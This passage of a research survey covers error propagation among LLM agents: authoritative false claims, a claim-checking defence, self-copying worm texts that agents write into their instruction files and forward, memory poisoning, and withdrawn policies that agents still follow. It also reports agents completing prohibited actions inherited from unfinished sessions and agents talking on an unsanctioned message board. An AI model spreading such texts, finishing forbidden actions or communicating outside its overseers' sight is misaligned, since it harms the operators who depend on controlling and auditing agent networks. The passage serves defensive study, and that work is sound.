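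An operator can use the condition to compare networks in which agents read each other's output, but it can't show that a chain is safe.

### The same claim with and without authority

The researchers also tested deliberate attacks, in which the false claim arrived as an ordinary message instead of a standing instruction. The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics problems and science questions, and the researchers checked whether the claim appeared in the agents' final result.

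A plainly stated claim appeared in at most 12% of final results for every framework and type of task except MetaGPT on mathematics, where it appeared in 47%. When the same kind of claim looked like an official instruction or a security warning, it appeared in 77% to 100% of final results in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both arrange their agents in a star, but LangGraph's figures were close to 100%, so the arrangement alone does not determine the outcome.

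These tests help explain the earlier figure of 100%, because the outdated notice had the authority of a standing instruction. An honest mistake usually starts without that authority but can gain it later. The invented package name became an instruction when a model wrote it into a skill file, and a worker's wrong figure becomes one when the manager's agent includes it in the next assignment.

### The cost of late correction

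To measure the effect of delay, the researchers intervened at different points and counted the rounds of work that already contained the error. The average was 1.0 when they intervened at the second message step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth.

The count covers only work done before the intervention, so it shows how much work someone would have to redo. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that agents increasingly resist correction, because it would rise with delay even if every agent accepted the correction at once.

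There is also evidence that errors become harder to find as they spread. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false figures at the first stage of a pipeline of agents. Later agents turned the figures into calculations, then into prose, then into conclusions that an editing stage approved. The chance of an error escaping detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second.

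This is because anyone can compare €1,450 with the invoice, but a reader checking a remark that the supplier is cheap would first have to find out what the remark was based on.

### Checking each claim before delivery

The team that planted the notice also built a defence, a program that intercepts every message between agents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, splits each message into single claims. For example, "The supplier charges €1,450 and delivers on Monday" contains two. A much smaller language model, DeBERTa-v3-small, then compares each claim with a record of claims the program has already confirmed.

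The program releases claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the sender keeps repeating the claim, the program eventually removes that claim and delivers the rest of the message.

Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the program has three modes for handling them. In "speed" mode it labels them as uncertain and delivers them, but does not add them to the confirmed claims. In "strict" mode it first checks all of them against outside evidence. In "balanced" mode it checks only those from agents that combine, summarise or decide, because more of the other agents depend on these agents.

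DeBERTa-v3-small is less accurate than GPT-4o-mini at this comparison, but its mistakes are safer. On a set of claims labelled by people, it accepted 2.3% of those the evidence did not support, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with plain and authoritative claims, and compared it with three alternatives. In self-review, each agent rereads its message before sending it. AGrail, a monitoring tool, replaces any message it flags as unsafe with a placeholder. The third alternative allows agents to act only in approved sequences. The table gives averages over the three types of task. Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, largely determine the cost.

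| Defence | Final result free of the claim | Free of the claim and task completed | Tokens per safe run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 56 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 31 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 22 |
| Approved sequences | 76% | 16% | 18 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 13 |

AGrail and the approved sequences kept the claim out mostly by preventing the agents from finishing. A high score in the first column alone doesn't show that a defense is useful, because switching off all the agents would score 100% there and 0% in the second column.

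The average for self-review also overstates how well it works, because a third of the runs used plain claims, which usually fail even without a defence. In those runs, 85% of final results were free of the claim. When the claim had authoritative wording, only 6% were free of it under self-review, compared with 93% under strict mode. An agent that has accepted a claim as an official instruction is unlikely to remove it on a second reading.

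Speed mode gives most of the protection for much less money. Strict mode adds five percentage points but uses almost three times as many tokens and takes 215 seconds per task instead of 150. Both modes did much worse than their averages in some cases. In LangGraph, when a claim looked like an official instruction in a data-analysis task, speed mode protected only 20% of runs and strict mode 97.5%. When a claim looked like a security warning in a science question, speed mode protected 82.5% and strict mode 45%. Strict mode may have done worse there because its check can mistakenly confirm a false claim, which is then recorded as verified for every agent.

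The researchers then removed parts of the defence one at a time, using strict mode. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs stayed free of the claim. Detecting false claims without blocking them raised this to only 3.1% and used almost five times as many tokens. Blocking without detection protected 14.4% of runs, and checking whole messages instead of single claims protected 40%.

The defence reduced β in the AutoGen mesh from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of affected agents at the end from 76% to 17% in speed mode and 8% in strict mode. That may not be enough to stop the false claim from spreading. Even in a mesh of three agents, where ρ(A) is 2, β · ρ(A) would be 0.10. If agents dropped errors as rarely as in the five-agent mesh, the claim would still spread, but more slowly. Slow spread matters little in a task that takes a few minutes, but more among agents that work together for months.

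Strict mode also needs something to check claims against, so the researchers built a knowledge base. The furniture company could build one from its invoices, but it would have to enter them correctly. If the misread €1,450 were the first confirmed claim in the record, the program would send the correct figure back to its author as a contradiction.

### Chains that removed errors

Agents can also reduce errors as they pass work along. Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three models write and revise answers on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in these 500 runs. Each model read the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored it for hallucination from 0 to 1, with a higher score when its claims had less support.

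In the 250 chains with three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the 250 chains with two models, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-model chains.

What happened to individual claims helps to explain how both numbers could fall. At each handoff, the next model corrected 35% of the claims the researchers tracked, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. It deleted another 11%, which lowers the hallucination score without adding anything correct. Almost 4% were correct claims that the model spoiled or needlessly removed.

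Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. In these chains GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last, so a later position also meant a different model. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, which suggests that having earlier answers to revise helped. With LLaMA-3-70B last, the scores were 0.26 and 0.27. On these figures, revision accounts for somewhat more than half of the drop in score and the change of model for the rest.

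The loss of accuracy may have little to do with revision. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, accuracy was 0.79, about the same as for the first answers. A single model that looked up documents before answering was more accurate, at 0.815, although its hallucination score of 0.352 was higher than the three-model chain's.

### What a seventeenfold amplification means

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT compared teams of agents on a larger scale. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks ranged from financial analysis to crafting objects in Minecraft. For each structure, they calculated an "error amplification" factor relative to a single agent.

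| Structure | Error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Star with some links between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Star | 4.4 | 46.3% |

It would be natural to read 17.2 as seventeen times as many wrong answers, but that is impossible. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another limit. If each of n independent agents fails with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

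1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p

so the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the table had no more than four agents.

The amplification factor measures how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in the agents' records. The ratio of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

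The high figure for independent agents also can't come from errors spreading between them, because these agents never read each other's work. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so their mistakes survived unchecked.

Adding a manager reduced omissions much more than numerical errors. Answers left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases with independent agents and 8.3% with a manager, while numerical errors fell from 23.2% to 18.3%. A manager combining several reports can easily detect that one lacks a delivery date, but it may have nothing to indicate that a price is wrong. With both a manager and links between workers, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, as rounding mistakes passed from one agent to the next.

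### Why the results differ

The models in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested had all learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later model could recognise many of an earlier one's errors without looking anything up. But no model could have learned from training whether a particular team's data source had moved. The agents that adopted the notice would have needed to check the source itself, and nothing in the notice suggested that they should.

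The studies also measure different things. A hallucination score is an average over all the claims in an answer. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, eight of them wrong, and later agents correct seven. The average improves greatly, with the share of wrong claims falling from 40% to 5%. But if the remaining error is the supplier's price, every agent that reads the report still gets the wrong price, and an experiment that tracks only the price would show complete failure.

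The planted error was also harder to spot than many of the mistakes agents make themselves, because the researchers chose a notice that was plausible and relevant to the task. Some failures involve no false statement. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 150 tasks in five frameworks without planting anything and identified 14 kinds of failure. A team can fail because its agents misunderstand their assignments or never check the result, and an experiment that follows one false sentence would miss both.

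A direct comparison would give the same models both kinds of error. Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with planted errors among their experiments but report no separate results for them. Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to judge an error by whether the next agent can check it. The furniture company's €1,450 figure resembles the notice about the data source more than a mistake about photosynthesis. No model learned that supplier's prices in training, so having more agents revise the budget will not correct the figure unless one of them opens the invoice.

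## Messages that make agents pass them on

The outdated notice that researchers planted in six frameworks spread because it looked relevant to the agents' work, though it contained no instruction to repeat it. Other texts include an instruction to pass them on, and they can spread even among agents that have no use for them.

In the furniture company example, an agent passes on the misread €1,450 only when its own task needs the price, so the figure reaches the budget and the stock order but not the agent that schedules deliveries. If the first agent adds, "Save this price in your notes and tell every agent you work with," the delivery agent may follow the instruction even though it doesn't need the price. Fan-out then depends on how many agents each reader can contact, whether or not those agents need the figure.

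The instruction to pass it on also makes the message easier to recognise. A reader can't tell from the figure alone that €1,450 is wrong, but can see the instruction. Legitimate messages sometimes include one too, though. An employee who discovered the error might well tell every agent to replace the figure and inform the others, and an agent that refused all such requests would miss the correction.

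Researchers first demonstrated self-copying messages in 2024. Morris II spread through simplified email assistants, Agent Smith used an image to spread through simulated populations of agents, and Prompt Infection spread as text between cooperating agents. By 2026, researchers were testing such messages on software that people use.

### Saving, acting and passing on

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, on a private network. OpenClaw agents reload a set of instruction files at every start, so text saved there outlasts the conversation it came from. A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent saved the text in these files, acted on it after a restart and passed it on during a routine conversation.

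Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The sending agent could try up to three times, and the average success rate on the first attempt was 46%. An agent that refuses a message once may therefore accept it later.

The researchers also let the text travel through chains of up to five agents, with 30 chains for each of three routes.

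| Route | Success rate per hop | Average chain length, in hops |
|---|---|---|
| Installed skill | 96% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 86% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 74% | 3.0 |

Skills and web pages carried the text unchanged, but agents rewrote it for each direct message, and the instructions became vaguer and less commanding as they spread. The five-hop limit cut off some chains that might have continued. But the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, was the most susceptible of the five models tested, so chains of other models would probably have been shorter.

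Some agents passed the text on without acting on it. Kimi-K2.5 acted on it in 48% of trials but passed it on in 55%. When the researchers blocked the commands that the text called for, it still spread in 70% of trials. An operator who watched only for harmful actions would have thought the network was healthy. The agents also did not remove the saved text themselves, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

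### One generation at a time

To keep spreading, a text must get the second and third agents to pass it on, as well as the first. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind Viruses* with agents that each had a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with its own files. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased both agents' context, leaving only what each had written in its files.

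Suppose the researchers run 20 conversations in every generation, however far the text spreads. The first affected agent talks to 20 new agents, each in a separate session. A language model judges whether each new agent adopted the text from the files it leaves behind. If ten adopted it, each of those ten talks to two new agents in the next generation. The share of conversations that end in adoption gives the adoption probability p for that generation. The text tends to keep spreading if each affected agent meets more than 1/p others.

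Agents that saved the text in the instruction file they loaded at every start passed it on in 55% of conversations, so each would need to meet about two others to keep it spreading. Agents that saved it in another file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up, so each would need to meet about six.

The researchers had selected these texts for their ability to spread, so an ordinary message would do much worse.

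Susceptibility varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even a text that the researchers had placed in its own instructions. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so greater ability did not guarantee resistance.

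Whether a text spread also depended on its content and on the model running the agents. In teams of six coding agents, a text promoting AI dominance over people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A text about protecting whales spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task of their own spread the texts less, largely because they lost track of the texts while working on the task.

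A short warning in the agents' instructions about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped transmission completely in the main tests. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with the warning, and none got past the first hop. The texts they could produce needed an explicit request to pass them on, and the warning led agents to notice such requests. It would do nothing against a wrong figure such as €1,450, which contains no request to notice.

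### What survives repeated retelling

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some texts for ten generations and found that a text could keep spreading after losing its original message. One text began by promoting American dominance. Each agent put the idea in its own words and mixed it with its standing instructions to be helpful. After several hops, agents were telling each other that they depended on the Linux computers they ran on. Agents still adopted the text about as often as before.

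Texts kept their meaning best when agents copied them word for word, but exact copies are also easy for a filter to find. Rewording tends to weaken a self-copying text, but an accidental error can still cause harm after it is reworded. An agent told that "the supplier is remarkably cheap" can place the same bad order as one given the wrong price of "€1,450".

### Taking over another agent's unfinished work

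Agents can also continue each other's mistakes without any request to copy them. An agent that takes over a half-finished job normally treats the earlier steps as settled. If the previous agent was about to pay a supplier that nobody had approved, the next one may make the payment.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 invented workplace scenarios, including refunds and software releases. They gave an agent the record of a session that had stopped just before a prohibited action, and the message "Continue". For comparison, they gave the same model a legitimate task and a direct request for the prohibited action. The table shows how often each model carried out the action.

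| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that almost never starts a prohibited action may still finish one already under way. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so a model with a true rate above 10% could easily score zero in the first column. The rate was clearly higher for the unfinished work than for the direct request with DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, but the increase could be due to chance for the other two models.

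Wu and colleagues describe this as an epidemic with mutation, contagion and recovery. They use "mutation" to mean an agent going wrong on its own, not a text changing as agents retell it. They tested only one handover at a time and did not observe an outbreak.

They did not measure recovery either, and their results show why it is hard to measure. In 60 runs where they cut the record off before the prohibited action, DeepSeek V4 Flash never took that action, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left 38 unresolved. To recover, an agent would have to recognise the mistake, stop acting on it and passing it on, and return to its proper task.

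In their model, the reproduction number depends on how long an agent stays affected:

R = (handovers per hour) × (hours until correction or isolation) × (adoption probability)

If an agent hands over work four times an hour, its mistake goes unnoticed for one hour, and half the recipients adopt the mistake, then R = 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2. If someone isolates the agent after 15 minutes, R falls to 0.5. The researchers did not measure the number of handovers or the time to correction, so their study gives no value of R for any real network.

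### Cleaning up during the spread

An operator can clean an affected agent by restoring its original files, but uncleaned agents keep spreading the text in the meantime. Suppose each affected agent affects b new agents per round, and operators clean a share g of the affected agents. If they clean only agents that were already affected when the round began, the number of affected agents changes each round by a factor of

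1 − g + b

The number falls only if b is less than g. This is the growth condition from the tests of the six frameworks, except that operators remove the error instead of agents dropping it. Since g can't be more than 1, this kind of cleaning can't stop a text that reaches more than one new agent per round.

Operators do better if they also clean the same share of the round's new cases before those agents can spread the text. The factor is then

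(1 + b) · (1 − g)

and the number falls if b is less than g/(1 − g).

| Share cleaned per round | Limit on b if new cases wait a round | Limit on b if operators clean new cases at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9 |

Suppose 100 agents are affected, b is 2 and operators clean half. If they leave new cases for later, 50 old cases and all 200 new ones remain. If they clean new cases at once, 150 of the 300 remain, which is still more than the original 100.

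Zhang and colleagues projected the spread of their text through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle. That gives b = 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. If operators clean half of the affected agents every cycle, the projected share of affected agents levels off at 37% for Kimi-K2.5 and 58% for Minimax-M2.5. The formulas imply that operators start cleaning new cases at once. Under that assumption, operators would have to clean more than 67% of affected agents per cycle to stop growth with Kimi-K2.5 and more than 81% with Minimax-M2.5.

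The projected spread died out under this cleaning only when each agent met one other per round. At the average success rate of 63%, each affected agent then affected an average of 0.63 others per round (b = 0.63), below the limit of 1. But if newly affected agents could not be cleaned until the next round, the limit would be 0.5, and the number of affected agents would grow by 13% per round.

Restoring an agent's files also restores its original susceptibility. The next affected agent it meets can persuade it again, much as the restarted IMPs accepted the bad updates from their neighbours. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect the text to return unless operators reset most affected agents at once. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), a simulation of extremist narratives, assumes instead that a recovered agent can never be affected again. Under that assumption, the narratives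 eventually run out of new ordinary agents to reach, but the simulation does not test whether real agents become immune.

Operators could give an agent some immunity by adding a warning when they clean it, much as BBN patched each IMP. In the Kimi-K2.5 example, a warning that fully protected half of all agents would lower b from 2 to 1. Cleaning slightly more than half of the affected agents at once would then stop the growth.

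Warnings were less effective in the AgentWorm tests. The strongest of three, which told agents not to change their own instruction files when others asked, lowered the success rate across four models from 65% to 37%. At 37% and five contacts per cycle, b would still be 1.85. Texts that arrived with an installed skill succeeded half the time despite this warning. The texts and models differed from those in *Mind Viruses*, so the results don't contradict each other, but an operator can't assume that a warning that stopped one text will stop another.

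### Links missing from the diagram

All these calculations assume that the operator knows which agents can reach each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though they were meant to be isolated from one another. A diagram of the intended network would have shown no links between them.

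Wu and colleagues found a similar opening in publicly available evaluation software. They started two test environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, and passed three freshly generated codes from one to the other. The two environments had separate files but shared a network. Turning off the receiver's network access blocked the transfer. The researchers supplied the address, so the test doesn't show that an agent would have found the link.

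A single overlooked link can make a clean-up fail. Suppose an operator believes each agent has one contact per cycle, so that b is 0.63 and cleaning half of all cases at once is enough. If a shared folder gives each agent a second contact, b is actually 1.26 and the text keeps spreading.

### Outside the laboratory

The test closest to normal use took place on an internal Microsoft platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting and messaging for weeks. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that a single message with instructions to forward it reached all six agents in the test group. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The IMPs on the ARPANET had likewise accepted and forwarded the three bad updates again and again.

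Resistance to attacks also spread on the platform. One agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

There is less evidence of self-copying messages on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from before mid-March 2026 and found about 2,000, from some 400 accounts, that were written to make agents pass them on. They found no clear case of a text passing from agent to agent over several hops. In the most prominent campaign, seven accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity died down soon after they stopped.

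Their selected texts also failed on a local imitation of Moltbook. Agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that discussions on the real network also faded quickly, with a half-life of less than one level of replies.

None of this rules out a more contagious text. The people who posted on Moltbook had probably not refined their messages over hundreds of trials. A text that fails to spread on a public forum may also still spread between agents that trust each other's messages.

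Most of the laboratory networks consisted of identical agents, so a text that persuades one agent is likely to persuade the next. In a mixed network, the text would sometimes reach a resistant model. But a mixed network can also have a susceptible agent at its hub, which testing identical agents in pairs would not reveal. The projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents assumes that all are equally susceptible and have five contacts each. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice because other messages would distract agents and people might notice the text.

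The runs also lasted only five or ten hops, or a few minutes. Agents in a company may collect notes for months, and nobody has tested whether a self-copying text would get lost among those notes or keep spreading through them. In some longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues saw signs that texts were changing in ways that helped them spread. A five-hop test could easily miss such changes.

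## Bad records in shared memory

The furniture company's agents search shared memory whenever a task requires a price, so a bad record there can spread without the instruction to pass it on that a self-copying message contains. The misread €1,450 can remain in memory for months before an agent retrieves it.

### How a record gets copied

An agent saves a record containing an error to shared memory. Later, another agent with a related task searches the memory, finds the record and relies on it. That agent then saves its own result, which repeats the error in new words and can mislead a third agent in the same way.

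Many stores search by similarity. Software turns each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. The search returns the records whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This finds records on the right subject but doesn't show whether they are true. A question about the supplier's price contains no price, so records that say "€1,450" and "€14,500" match it equally well. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three search methods on records that differed by a single digit, and none could separate the true ones from the false.

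Agents tend to imitate the records they find in memory. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. They gave three agents a set of correct examples and varied what each agent could add to the set while it worked.

| Agent's task | Original examples only | Every result saved | Only results that passed a strict check saved |
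|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about patient records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Recognising attacks on a network | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Saving everything made the first two agents worse than saving nothing, because they copied their own mistakes. The strict check compared each result with the known answer, which a company would rarely have. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and each read only its own records.

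A record differs from a message mainly in how long it lasts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that resets after each task discards what it learned, including its mistakes. If a message leads to an average of 0.3 new copies of an error, R is 0.3 and the error soon dies out. If a record leads to 0.3 new copies every week and stays in the store for ten weeks, R is 3 and the error spreads.

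### Counting the copies

Suppose that in each cycle ten tasks retrieve a given bad record, and each task writes one new record repeating the error with probability 0.3. Every bad record then produces three more per cycle, so the total grows by a factor of

1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4

| After cycle | Bad records if nobody intervenes | Bad records if someone deletes the original after cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
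| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 |

Deleting the original after two cycles removes one of 16 bad records, so a cycle later there are 60 instead of 64. Deleting it before any task had retrieved it would have prevented all the copies, but after one cycle the chance that no copy exists is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

The table assumes that each record reaches ten tasks of its own. If the company has only ten tasks per cycle that need the price, those tasks add about three bad records per cycle no matter how many already exist, making seven after two cycles. Deleting the original would then leave six. Growth is slower in this case, but the agent on each task finds more copies at once, which can make it more likely to believe them.

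### Three records from one reading

Say the budget agent saves "order budgeted at €1,450" and the letter agent saves "told the bank the supplier charges €1,450". A fourth agent that searches for the price now finds three matching records from three agents. All three go back to one misreading of one invoice, but unless the records include their source, the fourth agent can't tell that they aren't independent.

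Chen and colleagues measured how much this kind of agreement matters. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, so that no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, nine of which had the same wrong digit. At each step the model received eight records picked at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. No records were deleted, so the store held 160 after 150 steps.

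The table shows how often each model repeated a wrong figure, depending on how many of the eight records were wrong.

| Model | 4 of 8 wrong | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% |

The first column looks too good, because a model that knows nothing about the company has no reason to prefer the true figure when the records are evenly split. The data collection method probably explains part of this. Each store started with nine wrong records, so it could reach an even split only after the model had chosen the true figure several times. The column therefore comes mostly from cases in which the model happened to favour the true figure from the start.

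### When errors die out and when they take over

Chen and colleagues ran this test 220 times, with five models and 44 invented companies. More than half of the final records were wrong in 173 runs, and fewer than a third were wrong in 39. Only eight runs ended in between. The average share of wrong records was 79%, but only 8% of runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure, so an operator who knew only the average would misjudge almost every store.

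Let f be the share of wrong records among n, and let γ be the probability that the next record is wrong. The expected change in f from one new record is

(γ − f) / (n + 1)

On average, then, an error dies out if agents repeat it less often than it occurs in the store, but this doesn't predict the outcome of a single run. Four of the five models started with γ below f, and most of their runs still ended with mostly wrong records. In two of Gemma's runs, with different invented companies, seven of the first eight records the model saw were wrong. In one run it gave the true figure and did so again in 147 of the next 149 answers, while in the other it gave the wrong figure and never wrote the true one. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after about two steps predicted the outcome. The researchers could not explain why it was settled so early.

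A store that starts out mostly right can still end up mostly wrong. This happened in 10 of Gemma's 20 runs when only one of the ten initial records was wrong. Larger models did no better in the original test with nine wrong records, which ended badly in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Models resisted errors about things they knew. When the records were about real capital cities and one in ten started out wrong, only about 5% of runs ended with mostly wrong records. The supplier's price is more like the invented company's figure, because models wouldn't already know it.

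When the researchers replaced random selection with similarity search, the share of runs that ended with a mostly wrong store fell from 53% to 3% if one record in ten was wrong at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% if nine in ten were wrong. The search kept returning the same eight records, so the model hardly ever read newer ones, and a store tended to keep the answer it started with. The furniture company's first record of the price is wrong, so its store would tend to keep the wrong price.

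Early corrections worked better than late ones. The researchers added 15 true records to stores that had started with nine wrong ones, varying only when they added them. They ran each condition 15 times. Three runs ended mostly wrong when the true records came first, five when they were spread out, and six when they came last, compared with seven when none were added. A true record lowers the wrong share more in a small store, multiplying it by 10/11 in a store of ten records but by 150/151 in a store of 150. In a larger test, with 45 true records and 220 runs for each timing, the timings ranked in the same order. The wrong share still reached an average of 59% of its possible maximum with early correction and 77% with late correction.

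Checking new answers against the records already in a store can make the store less accurate. When the model could save only answers that agreed with most of the records it retrieved, stores that began mostly wrong ended about 99% wrong.

### What a falling score conceals

Chen and colleagues also built stores with a known share of wrong records to examine what a drop in accuracy means. They asked each question eight times, with a new random selection of records each time. With 90% of the records wrong, four models gave the right answer in 13% to 23% of single attempts, but at least one of the eight attempts was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. The gap between these two measures averaged 38 percentage points across all stores with at least half their records wrong.

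They conclude that the falling score reflects a loss of consistency and that the information is still there. An operator who looked only at the score might think the right figure had disappeared, although removing the wrong records would be enough to restore it.

This is useful to someone repairing the store but less useful to an agent that needs the price now, because conflicting answers don't show which one is right. The conclusion also applies only to stores that never delete anything. If agents shorten or remove old records, the true one may be gone.

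### Withdrawn records that agents still follow

An operator who finds a bad record may mark it as withdrawn instead of deleting it, so that auditors can see what the agents relied on. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such marks work. They put an old policy and its replacement into five memory systems, then asked agents running nine models to choose an action after an ordinary search. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release.

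Some of the systems can store a record that is already marked as withdrawn. In a second test, the systems received both policies as plain text and had to recognise the change themselves.

| System | With the old policy already marked | With plain text only |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it first, and agents followed it in 44% of trials | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, filter switched off | Returned it first, and agents followed it in 42% of trials | Never marked it |
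| mem0, standard settings | Withheld it | Never marked it |
| langmem and cognee | Deleted it | Never marked it |
| Zep | Cannot store a record already marked | Marked it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from applications |

Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 ranked the old policy above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the more absolute language that old policies often used. The agents received the text of both policies without the mark identifying the old one as outdated, so they couldn't tell which was current. Telling the agents to ignore outdated policies lowered the share of trials in which they followed the old one only from 43% to 37%. Removing marked records from the search results lowered it to zero in 1,620 trials.

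The filter therefore works if the system has marked the record and the application can see the mark. In the plain-text test, which is closer to normal use, most of the systems failed to mark the record.

A filter that removes an old policy can still fail to stop a mistake from spreading once an agent has saved a decision based on that policy. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers took cases where an agent had followed the old policy and saved its decision directly as a new record. The filter removed the old policy but let the decision through because it was a current record. Agents at the next three steps repeated the mistake in 72%, 79% and 83% of runs. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal processing instead, only 22 of 358 stayed in the store as current records, and agents repeated the mistake in 8% to 13% of runs.

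A second agent reviewing the decision rarely caught the error when it used the same store. The reviewer looked up the policy with its own query and did not see the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had followed the withdrawn policy, the reviewer also followed it in 96% of runs. The figure was still 82% when the first agent saved nothing to the store, so most of the agreement came from both agents reading the same withdrawn policy.

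In these tests, old text remained in the withdrawn record and the agent's own note. Shen and colleagues did not measure summaries, search indexes or caches, which can also hold old text. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in derived copies, and that an old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

An error can also return after someone deletes the record containing it. Suppose an agent concludes from the wrong price that the company should always order chairs in bulk, and saves this as a rule. If an employee deletes the rule, the records of past bulk orders remain, and an agent that looks through them for lessons may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. In most of the six settings they examined, rules drawn from work done under a poorly performing rule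 were more likely to perform poorly themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because difficult tasks could make both the old and the new rules look bad.

### The case for keeping the memory

Without shared memory, every agent that needed the price would have to read the smudged invoice, and several might misread it the same way. An employee who corrected one agent would have to correct the next one too. A correction in shared memory can reach all of them. Similarly, one agent's post about privacy helped others on Microsoft's internal platform refuse attacks.

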